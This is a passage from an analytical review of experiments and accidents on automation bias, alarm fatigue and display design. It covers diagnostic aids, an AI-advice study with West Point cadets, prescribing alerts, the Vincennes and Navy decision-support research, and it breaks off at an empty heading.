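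The aid had also failed to sound the alarm for two earlier faults. Of the students who had never seen it miss a fault, 80% overlooked the first one, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses during their training. The two groups did about equally well on the second, so a single real failure seems to have made most of the first group more watchful. It did not protect them from the wrong diagnosis, so people apparently learned to doubt the alarm but not the diagnoses.

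Manzey and colleagues then ran two larger experiments with a similar task. In the first, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without one. When the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. In the second, which involved 88 students, only 11 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and nine of those had never seen the aid fail before.

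| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened everything needed | Had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | about 80% of those who accepted it | about 20% of those who accepted it |
| Manzey and colleagues, first | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Neither of the simple explanations is enough. Many people did not look at all the information they needed, as Skitka had concluded, but a substantial minority, and in one experiment a majority, looked at all of it and still made errors.

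The proportions probably differ because people checked more thoroughly in some experiments than in others. The students in the 2008 experiment opened only about 60% of the relevant readings on average, while those in the first of the later experiments opened more than 90% of the readings they strictly needed. When nearly everyone checks, most of the remaining errors must come from people who checked. Making people open more readings might therefore prevent many of the errors made without checking, but not those made despite checking.

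The logs also give some support to the cost-benefit account of checking. In the first of the later experiments, students completed 98% of the steps needed to verify a diagnosis when it took two readings, but 91% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. Most of those who skipped steps in the hardest checks had the most highly automated aid, which did the repair work for them. Surprisingly, this did not make them significantly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis.

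### Looking without seeing

The students who opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis seem to have missed the conflict between the two, rather than noticed it and sided with the computer. They went through the readings at their usual pace, while students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the numbers puzzled them.

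In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the student had seen. Five students had opened everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of them could describe the contradictory readings, and that student could not clearly explain the choice. The other four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but it was much lower. Of the 77 students who had caught the error, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

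The three students' mistake closely resembles the pilots' phantom memories, but a log recorded the students opening the reading. This makes it less likely that phantom memories occur only in people who never looked. But the students answered after accepting the diagnosis, which could have changed what they remembered rather than what they saw. The timing data from the first experiment support the other explanation, that they weren't paying attention when they looked. The group had only four people, which is too few to say how common this is.

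These students had done what the experimenters asked, and a supervisor watching the log would have found nothing wrong. Telling them to check the readings would not have helped, since they already had. Alberdi (2009) similarly warns that the word "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of why people make errors with computer support, and so lead to remedies that don't work.

People check more when they notice conflicting information. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots who encountered a conflict took longer to reach a diagnosis, opened more information and double-checked more of it. But under time pressure, pilots searched significantly less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate. This is evidence that hurried crews verify less, but it doesn't show that they follow the computer more.

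### Cadets, civilians and an AI adviser

The most recent of these experiments used a military task and an adviser described as artificial intelligence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets judged whether each aircraft in a set of pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

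After five practice pictures, each cadet judged ten more, with either seven or ten seconds for each. The cadet first gave an answer, then in most cases received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep the answer or change it. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

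Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. They found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a way that resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject tend to overestimate their grasp of it. For the new study, the researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in that sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

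On the five easier pictures, participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier cases with AI advice, including those in which it was right.)

Those rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because people whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to it. During practice, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If each group did equally well on the easier pictures, wrong advice would have contradicted the same shares of their answers. When given wrong advice, the public would then have abandoned a correct answer about 35% of the time, and the cadets about 11%.

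The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognizing aircraft, rather than better at judging AI. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have fully accounted for it.

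Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training might explain the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the public, but in the statistical model, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice. This weakens the case that AI education protected the cadets. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the cadets were mostly men. It would be premature to redesign officer training around this result.

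Neither group was significantly more likely to change its answers when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human analyst, so "automation bias" may be the wrong name for this effect. The participants seem to have deferred to the adviser, whether human or AI, much as the Vincennes's air-warfare officer deferred to a colleague.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched public sample made almost no distinction. The cadets' use of the description was sensible, but the advice was right or wrong at random, so a well-tested adviser was no more accurate than an untested one. The experiment therefore cannot show that the cadets' habit leads to better decisions. It also does not show how people respond to a real AI system that explains its advice or responds to objections, since the participants saw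 only a short recommendation with a label on it.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also make mistakes by ignoring correct advice from a computer. Psychologists call reluctance to follow computer advice *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of cases among the cadets and 45.1% among the public, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

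Those percentages are almost certainly misleading. Aversion should count only cases in which a person kept their first answer after correct advice contradicted it. But 702 people each judged five easier pictures, with AI advice on about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 cases. The paper's total for the public is 1,592, so it seems to include every easier case with AI advice. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had probably given the correct answer at first and had nothing to change.

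In the other experiments, people rarely rejected good advice. Skitka's students who had the aid got 83 of the 88 events right when the aid was right, so they ignored or rejected correct instructions on at most about 6% of events. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly when the aid was right, so they must have accepted almost every correct diagnosis.

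Skitka's students failed on about five events when the aid was right and about four when they followed its wrong instructions (commission errors). They rarely failed when the aid was right, but it was right so often that these failures slightly outnumbered the commission errors. Some of the five were probably slips of the finger or late responses, so not all of them are evidence of distrust.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Their account is not quite right, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and the senior officers apparently overlooked its altitude reading rather than rejecting it.

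The difference matters for the remedy, because general distrust of computers would not have helped that crew and can easily make things worse. If an aid is right 95% of the time and a wary operator rejects one recommendation in ten without checking it, then per 100 recommendations the operator rejects, on average, 9.5 good ones and only half of a wrong one.

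## Experiments on overload, alarms and crowded displays

Most of the experiments with decision aids varied the aid but not the workload, so they could not test whether overload makes people obey a computer too readily. The closest to a direct test was an experiment on electronic prescribing, which found no effect of workload.

### When checking is hard work

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias among people with only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis instead of monitoring and when checking the aid's answer was complicated. Many researchers had thought that the bias arose only when people had several tasks at once. The 1993 gauge experiments suggested this, since people with nothing else to do caught nearly every failure, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* made competing tasks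 central to its explanation.

The difference makes sense because someone watching a gauge can verify the automation with a glance, while a doctor who wants to verify a computer's interpretation of a heart trace has to redo much of the interpretation. The doctor may be tempted to skip this even when not busy. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to be associated with cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands, whether the load comes from one hard judgment or several easy tasks.

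This supports a version of the causal claim, but not very strongly. The review compared experiments that differed in many ways besides how hard the checking was. Few of them reported a statistical comparison with people working without an aid, and people probably make more errors on hard tasks whether or not they have an aid.

The same problem affects one of the clearest positive results. Bailey and Scerbo gave some people gauges with the danger zones marked, and others raw numbers whose limits they had to remember. People monitored the raw numbers less well. That could mean they relied on the automation more, but remembering the limits for four kinds of reading would be harder than checking marked gauges even without automation.

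### Alerts that were wrong

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) included a comparison without an aid. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The danger was serious in most scenarios and potentially lethal in one.

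In three scenarios, the prescribing software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. In the last three, the students had no alerts. They could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the experimenters had told them to double-check the alerts and to believe the reference if the two conflicted.

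The researchers also varied the load. A short scenario had three medicines and six pieces of information to consider, while a long one had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. A third scenario was short but interrupted the student, who had to stop reading the drug reference to find three facts, remember them and calculate a dose.

| Scenario | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed it, wrong alerts | Rejected a safe medicine, no alerts | Rejected it, wrong alerts |
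|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 46% | 79% | 3% | 69% |
| Short, with an interruption | 55% | 79% | 6% | 59% |
| Long | 48% | 75% | 13% | 64% |

Wrong alerts clearly caused both omission and commission errors, while correct alerts cut the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine from about half to 8%. But the figures in the columns for wrong alerts don't rise from the first row to the others, although they should if overload makes people over-rely on an aid. The only statistically significant difference between those rows was that students without alerts rejected more safe medicines in the long scenarios.

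The prediction failed, though the test was not severe. The long scenarios did not make students without alerts miss significantly more dangerous medicines, and Lyell and colleagues suspected that the difference in complexity had been too small. The interruption may also have been too mild, since the half-finished order was still on the screen when the student returned. The experiment was designed to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more. By a rough calculation, the results for the long scenarios are compatible with a rise of up to about seven points in either kind of error.

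A more basic limitation is that these students seem to have set their own pace, which the crew of the Vincennes could not do. The students took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on a short scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a long one. A student who needs more time and takes it is working harder but is not overloaded.

An earlier experiment with general practitioners avoids one of these objections. According to Lyell and colleagues, harder cases made the doctors less accurate when they worked without advice, so the manipulation of difficulty worked. But difficulty did not affect how often wrong advice led them to make a commission error. Two null results from prescribing tasks don't settle the question for cockpits, but they are more relevant to the causal claim than any of the accident reports.

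### Less reading, but no more obedience

The software in the prescribing experiment also logged when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyzes these logs and shows that load did affect checking. When students opened the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time reading it in short scenarios and 20% in long ones. Based on the median times, that is about 18 seconds of reading per medicine in the short scenarios and 8 seconds in the long ones.

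With the extra medicines, the students did less than half as much reading per medicine, as both the cost-benefit and the attentional accounts would predict. They did not make more errors when alerts were wrong, perhaps because they were about as likely to open the reference that mattered as they were with fewer medicines. They presumably read faster or looked up fewer of the harmless medicines.

The alerts also reduced checking. Students spent 34% of their time in the reference when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were right. According to the analysis, less checking very likely caused more errors. This is plausible, since students who never opened the relevant reference had little chance of discovering that an alert was wrong. But differences between students could explain part of the link, because a student who knows less about medicines may both check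 less and make more mistakes.

When the software warned against a safe medicine, 46% of the students who opened the medicine's reference page still rejected it, although the page contradicted the alert. This error was far more common than in the Berlin experiments, perhaps because a page of drug information takes longer to understand than a gas-flow reading. Students who rejected the safe medicine had spent a smaller share of their time reading than those who prescribed it.

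The finding that fits the overload claim least well is that students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught it. If overload were causing the omissions, the students who missed it should have experienced higher load. However, the checking may itself have produced the load, since looking up a medicine and comparing it with a patient's history takes effort. Students who relied on the lack of a software alert would have avoided that effort.

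### More information and more confidence

More information can make decisions worse without increasing reliance on a computer. Cummings and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which operators supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles that could change targets in flight. Operators performed worse and understood the situation less well with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two. Air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues treat these results as narrow, and the agreement on 16 is probably partly a coincidence. The finding shows that people can reach a limit even when the machines do all the steering, but not what the operators did about the computer's advice once they had reached it.

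More information can also make people more confident. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had 32 people, including practicing clinical psychologists, read a real man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated how many they had right. Between the first part and the last, their confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, where guessing would have given 20%.

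Oskamp's readers had no deadline and no computer, so overload does not explain their rising confidence. The case history may also have been almost useless for answering the questions, in which case the extra pages added little evidence. Some cockpit data is similarly unhelpful. A crew that has looked at a dozen readings may feel that it has checked thoroughly, even if none of them bears on the question. If confidence grows with the amount read, a crowded display could lead crews to check less on quiet flights as well as busy ones.

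### An arrow and a nuclear device

The layout of a display can make people miss things even when the display shows little. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, studied symbols like those a helmet-mounted display projects in front of the wearer's eyes. Eight military and eight civilian participants stood in a virtual-reality room and searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines while monitoring information on the display. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and turned into an aiming mark once the target came into view.

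Sometimes the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which the participants had less reason to expect. The experimenters had told them that reporting it took priority over everything else. The arrow helped people find the ordinary targets, but it also drew their attention away from the device. People were more likely to detect expected targets than unexpected ones, even when the unexpected ones were more important.

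The arrow made the work easier by reducing the area these participants had to search, which should have left them more attention for the rest of the scene. They seem to have used it as a substitute for searching rather than a place to start, much as Skitka's students used the aid's announcements in place of the gauges. This is over-reliance on a display rather than an effect of having too much to look at.

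The experiment also compared two ways of drawing the cue. In one, the arrow stayed in the center of the person's view, and the aiming mark appeared there too. In the other, the arrow was at the edge of the view, and the mark appeared over the target. People found the nuclear device more often with the second layout. Both layouts gave the same guidance about the same targets, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

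An arrow on a display both guides attention and adds clutter, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a 2024 doctoral thesis, tried to separate them by using uninformative cues, which add clutter without guidance. (Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere.) Informative cues impaired the search for uncued targets, both on an ordinary display and in virtual reality. Uninformative cues had less consistent effects, and in virtual reality the results were closer to those with no cues at all. Informative cues therefore seem to narrow attention more consistently than uninformative ones.

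People's experience of the cue matters as well as its appearance. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets, using cues that were correct either 100% or 75% of the time. Yeh reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000) that the narrowing of attention depended on the cue's reliability. If the symbol had just been too bright to ignore, its reliability should have made no difference.

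Moving the symbols elsewhere has drawbacks too. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. With the helmet display, people didn't have to look down and the cues were more useful, but the symbols could obscure small targets that had no cue. The benefit outweighed this drawback, though it might not when the uncued target matters most.

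Removing half of the other aircraft from the large screens on the Vincennes would have reduced the amount of data, but it would not have put the altitude where the captain was looking.

### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm is also a cue, and people often ignore it. Part of the reason is arithmetic. For example, a system might repeatedly check a machine for a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It might detect 99% of faults and give a false alarm in only 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

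In 100,000 checks, there are 100 faults, and the system sounds an alarm for 99 of them. It also sounds an alarm in 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Of the 1,098 alarms in total, 99 are true, or about 9%. An operator who assumes every alarm is false will be right 91% of the time, even though the manufacturer can accurately call the system 99% reliable.

Even a system that caught every fault would raise the share of true alarms only to 9.1%. To make half the alarms true, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one-tenth. If they instead added a second sensor with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, a fault would be present about 91% of the time when both sounded. This is a good argument for verification, but only when the errors are independent. The Royal Majesty's two position estimates, for example, agreed perfectly but were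 both wrong.

Operators learn from experience that only 9% of alarms are true, which can be discouraging. About two in five would hear at least ten false alarms before their first true one. Ignoring alarms may still be a mistake, because an alarm that is probably false can be worth checking. By the cost-of-checking formula, if a look takes one minute and catching a fault saves 500, looking after each alarm saves about 45 minutes on average. Ignoring the alarm would make sense only if the look took much longer than a minute, as it might when many alarms arrive together.

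People also override alarms for reasons unrelated to false alarms. In 8% of the scenarios where the prescribing software was right, students overrode its warning and prescribed the dangerous medicine. Some explained that it was the patient's usual dose or named the condition they wanted to treat, apparently finding these reasons stronger than the alert.

### Compliance and reliance

The 9% figure applies only to alarms. In the example, the system stays silent in 98,902 checks and is wrong in just one of them. The operator should therefore treat alarms with some doubt but can relax almost completely when there are none.

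Researchers call these two responses compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alarm prompts and reliance, more narrowly than in everyday use, as the tendency not to act while no alarm sounds. A rational operator would comply less if the system gave more false alarms and rely on it less if it missed more faults. False alarms would not affect reliance, because they are not evidence about whether silence can be trusted.

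In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to judge whether its needle had left a safe range, which changed on every trial. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the needle left the safe range in half of them.

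A quarter of the students worked without an aid, and another quarter had a perfect one that sounded an alert for every failure. The rest had aids that made 32 errors each, either all false alarms or all misses. These students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silent trials in which nothing was wrong | Agreement with the aid when it was wrong | Time to respond to a true alarm |
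|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | – | 0.41 seconds |
| Gave false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 35% | 1.69 seconds |
| Missed failures | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 5% | 0.37 seconds |

As expected, students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves, and they caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. When the aid did sound an alarm, they responded as fast as students with a perfect aid, so the misses had not made them doubt its alarms.

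False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, which Dixon and colleagues attribute to double-checking the gauge. These students also distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than students with no aid. Although they knew the aid gave false alarms, they agreed with about a third of them, or around 11 per student.

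The false alarms reduced reliance as well, which a rational operator would not have allowed. When this aid was silent, the gauge was always in range, so the students could have ignored the gauge and attended to the joystick. But they followed the target poorly even before anything had happened in a trial. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and between about 100 and 130 for the other two groups. (The gap between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant, so it is not clear that false alarms disrupted the joystick task more than misses did.)

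Eye movements show a similar pattern. In Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, participants flew simulated drones with monitors that were 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms shifted people's attention toward the raw data and away from their other tasks.

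There are a few possible reasons. The aid that gave false alarms interrupted people more often, 72 times compared with 40 for the perfect one. A false alarm is also more noticeable than a miss, so it may damage trust in the whole system. Or people may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, though if so, it didn't make them faster. An experiment that gave every group the same number of interruptions could test the first explanation.

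The exact figures are unlikely to apply to a real control room, because each group had only eight students, the aid was wrong 40% of the time, and failures were much more common than they would be there. Still, the direction of the effects matters for the causal claim. The false alarms gave the students more signals to deal with and made their other work worse, but the students also trusted the aid less and checked the raw data more, which is nearly the opposite of complacency.

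### Alarms in hospitals and control rooms

Hospital monitors produce so many alarms that staff almost unavoidably neglect some. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors generated more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false, close to the 91% in the invented example.

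*Alarm fatigue* is the usual term for when staff exposed to many alarms respond slowly or not at all. In a study published in 2015, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital. The nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more alarms that needed no action had sounded in the previous two hours. This is better evidence of alarm fatigue than a count of false alarms alone.

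This fits the fall in compliance that Dixon and colleagues found, but "fatigue" may be the wrong word. A nurse who has just seen that a patient's sensor is loose has a good reason not to hurry to its next alarm. Shifts with many alarms may also be busier, so a nurse could be slow because another child needed help. Researchers can't tell from response time alone whether a nurse had judged the alarm or was too busy to do so.

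The best-known flood of alarms in a control room came during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, the reactor lost cooling water, and hundreds of alarms and warnings went off in a short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring some of the information that didn't fit them.

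That is a clear case of overload leading people to neglect what their instruments showed. But the control room also had no indication that the valve was open and no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor core. The operators inferred the level from a different reading, which misled them. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think, but would not have provided either missing reading.

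## Trials of training and display design

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the crew of the Vincennes had the reading they most needed, the airliner's altitude, but not on the large screens. The papers released by the U.S. Department of Defense include Fogarty's proposal to show altitude there and Crowe's suggestion that the screens also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Crowe's suggestion would have been more useful, because someone who glances once at "12,000" can't tell whether the altitude is rising or falling.

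Fogarty also asked the Navy to look for a way to make the identification supervisor's range gate follow the selected aircraft automatically. A gate that moved with the airliner would probably not have picked up a military code from the runway. He told Rogers to strengthen the air-defense post and to stop using his main adviser on air threats as a radio talker. He suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated attackers. He also wanted a study of stress on the crews of ships like the Vincennes, and Crist added that battle simulations should measure how people cope with "peak overloads".

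Crist rejected one proposal that might have helped pilots, a warning that would state the aircraft's transponder code, position, altitude, course and speed. He thought the Navy had already revised its warnings enough. The secretary of defense approved the rest, with a few changes, on August 19, 1988.

The Navy carried out the research on stress but was much slower to show the altitude trend. Eight years later, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers using conventional systems still had to infer whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The 1988 papers record only the instructions, so they don't show what became of the range gate or the air-defense post.

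### The Navy's research program

The Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program began in response to two disasters. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) point out that the captain of the Vincennes fired on a harmless aircraft, while the captain of the Stark did not fire on a dangerous one. A remedy that only made captains slower to fire would have prevented the first disaster but made the second more likely.

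Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, lists the program's five aims: to define and measure the critical decisions, to examine how stress affects them, and to develop principles for decision support, training and displays. Earlier programs had mostly tried to give commanders more time by processing data faster.

The researchers first watched experienced teams work through simulated missions on existing displays. According to Morrison and colleagues, officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment of a threat no matter what they learned later.

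These errors closely match the rival explanations of what went wrong on the Vincennes, including the reused track number and scenario fulfillment. They all occurred in a simulator, so they can happen without the extreme stress of battle. The Navy medical team's "highly implausible" therefore looks too strong, at least for a single operator, though this doesn't settle which error happened on July 3.

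### A display that remembers

The program's prototype display was meant to leave decisions to the officers and present data the ship already had in a form they could use quickly. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path each time an officer selected it. Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current identification and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. A later version of the display had an arrow beside each altitude to show whether it was rising, steady or falling.

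Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version on eight expert teams, focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in an order that varied between teams. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
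| Critical aircraft and ships identified, early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical aircraft and ships identified, late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and use of fire-control radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |

The last result would have mattered on the Vincennes, where the voice circuits were crowded. Officers who can read an altitude themselves don't need to hear it from a colleague, so they can't mishear it.

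But the trial is better evidence for preventing another Stark than another Vincennes. It measured whether teams noticed threats and defended themselves in time, and these results do not count the harmless aircraft they would have shot down. The officers rated the panel of evidence highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that was only their opinion. Because the researchers did not test the panels separately, the trial also can't show whether the altitude plot alone, a far simpler change, would have provided most of the benefit.

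### Training the team

The program also tried to train crews to support each other. In the experiment Green describes, the tactical action officer periodically told the team how he saw the situation, so the others needed to speak up only when they knew something that didn't fit his account. Team members also learned to watch for overloaded colleagues and help them. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 30 students formed six teams, four of which received the training. Each team completed a low-stress and a high-stress scenario before the training session and another of each afterward.

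Green concluded that the training significantly changed performance, but found no conclusive effect of stress level. The study had so few teams that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the stress was mild compared with combat. Still, the lack of a clear effect is slightly at odds with the program's founding idea that stress causes bad decisions.

Sharing one officer's view of the situation can reinforce a mistake. On the Vincennes, nearly everyone already believed the aircraft was an F-14, and regularly announcing this might have entrenched the error. The training would have helped only if it made operators who saw an ordinary civilian code or a slow climb more willing to say so, and made the captain more willing to listen. One officer did suggest that it was a commercial aircraft, but the F-14 label stayed.

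The program's final experiment combined training with the display. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team*, describe 96 Navy officers in 16 six-person teams, half of which received both the training and the display and half neither. They cite an analysis showing that the combination improved decision making. The raters did not know which teams had received the training and display, but the researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random. Because no team received only one of the two, the comparison also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the display.

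The training also took time. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith estimated that the program's full training would take about 12½ hours. They cut it to five and a half, plus a 45-minute tutorial on the display for the two senior officers. That is short by military standards, but teams given the training and display still spent two days on the experiment, while the other teams spent one. An extra day of almost any relevant instruction might have helped them.

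### Fewer alerts, and what they leave out

Another way to deal with neglected data is to show less of it. McFarlane and Berger, in *The HSI Implications of a New Naval Combat System Alerting Technology*, describe software for Aegis that moves non-critical alerts to other parts of the display and gives operators more control over when they deal with them. They report that the software increased operators' capacity to process critical alerts.

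Hospitals have tried something similar with real patients. In 2014 Whalen and colleagues reported that a heart unit at Boston Medical Center had changed its monitors' settings so that alarms needing no action stayed silent. The number of audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. This was a before-and-after comparison on one unit, and the drop in alarms doesn't show whether more patients survived.

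Both changes depend on the alerts being sorted correctly. If the software wrongly files a warning as non-critical, operators who have learned to trust the sorting may never look for it. Changes meant to keep operators from neglecting data could therefore lead to new omission errors. None of these displays would stop a crew from believing a wrong reading, and a clear display might make a wrong reading more persuasive, so remedies for over-trust have to make people check the readings.

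### Letting trainees see the failure

Telling people that a computer can be wrong has little effect. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and all but one still followed at least one wrong instruction. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the simulated spacecraft life-support system to test whether experiencing errors works better than a warning. They told some of the 24 participants that the diagnostic aid could make mistakes, and let others experience its mistakes during training. Those who had experienced the mistakes later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. The researchers concluded that this training reduced complacency but might not prevent it completely.

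The training probably works best against the kind of failure it includes, since the other Berlin students, who saw the alarm miss faults, learned to doubt the alarm but not the diagnoses. An airline that shows pilots only silent failures should not expect them to question a false fire warning.

Showing failures too often in training can also lead people to waste time on checks at work. Suppose that the computer is wrong in 1 case out of 10 during training but only 1 in 1,000 at work, that a check takes one minute, and that each error caught saves 500 minutes. Trainees who expect the training rate at work will check everything. Over 1,000 cases, they will spend 1,000 minutes on checks and save 500. Instructors could reduce this problem by telling trainees that failures are rarer at work, though that might also weaken the lesson.

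### Making people answer for their accuracy

Accountability has reduced errors in trials with students but not with pilots. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors than others. The benefit depended on what the students were accountable for, so an employer who judges operators mainly on speed should not expect the same result.

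In the 1998 experiment with glass-cockpit pilots, however, being held accountable by the experimenters had no significant effect. Only the pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with more checking. The likeliest reason for the difference is that professional pilots already answer for their mistakes, sometimes with their lives, so an experimenter can add little pressure. The same would apply to the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes, who already had strong reasons to want to be right.

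### Giving the task back

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried briefly returning an automated task to people. Participants did the usual engine-gauge, joystick and fuel-tank tasks for three 30-minute sessions. Halfway through, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. A second group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly, and the gauges stayed automated for everyone else. All the groups had caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more.

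On this evidence, a period of manual control helps people's monitoring as well as their skills. Bainbridge's argument implied that it would do less for monitoring. It's not clear why monitoring improved. The manual period gave people practice, but it also broke up the routine and made them deal with every fault themselves, which may have reminded them that faults were common. In an airliner, ten minutes of manual control would usually pass without a fault, so pilots wouldn't get that reminder.

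Switching off an aid that is usually right can also lead to more mistakes. Skitka's students got about five more events in every 100 right with their aid than without it. If they worked without it for ten minutes in every hour, they would have to deal correctly with about 56% of the aid's failures in the remaining time, instead of 48%, to get as many events right overall as with the aid always on. That seems achievable, provided that no mistake during the manual period is especially dangerous.

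Airlines already give pilots some practice in manual flying, and since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged them to allow it when conditions permit. The main purpose of this advice is to maintain pilots' flying skills, and it does not test whether they monitor better afterward.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

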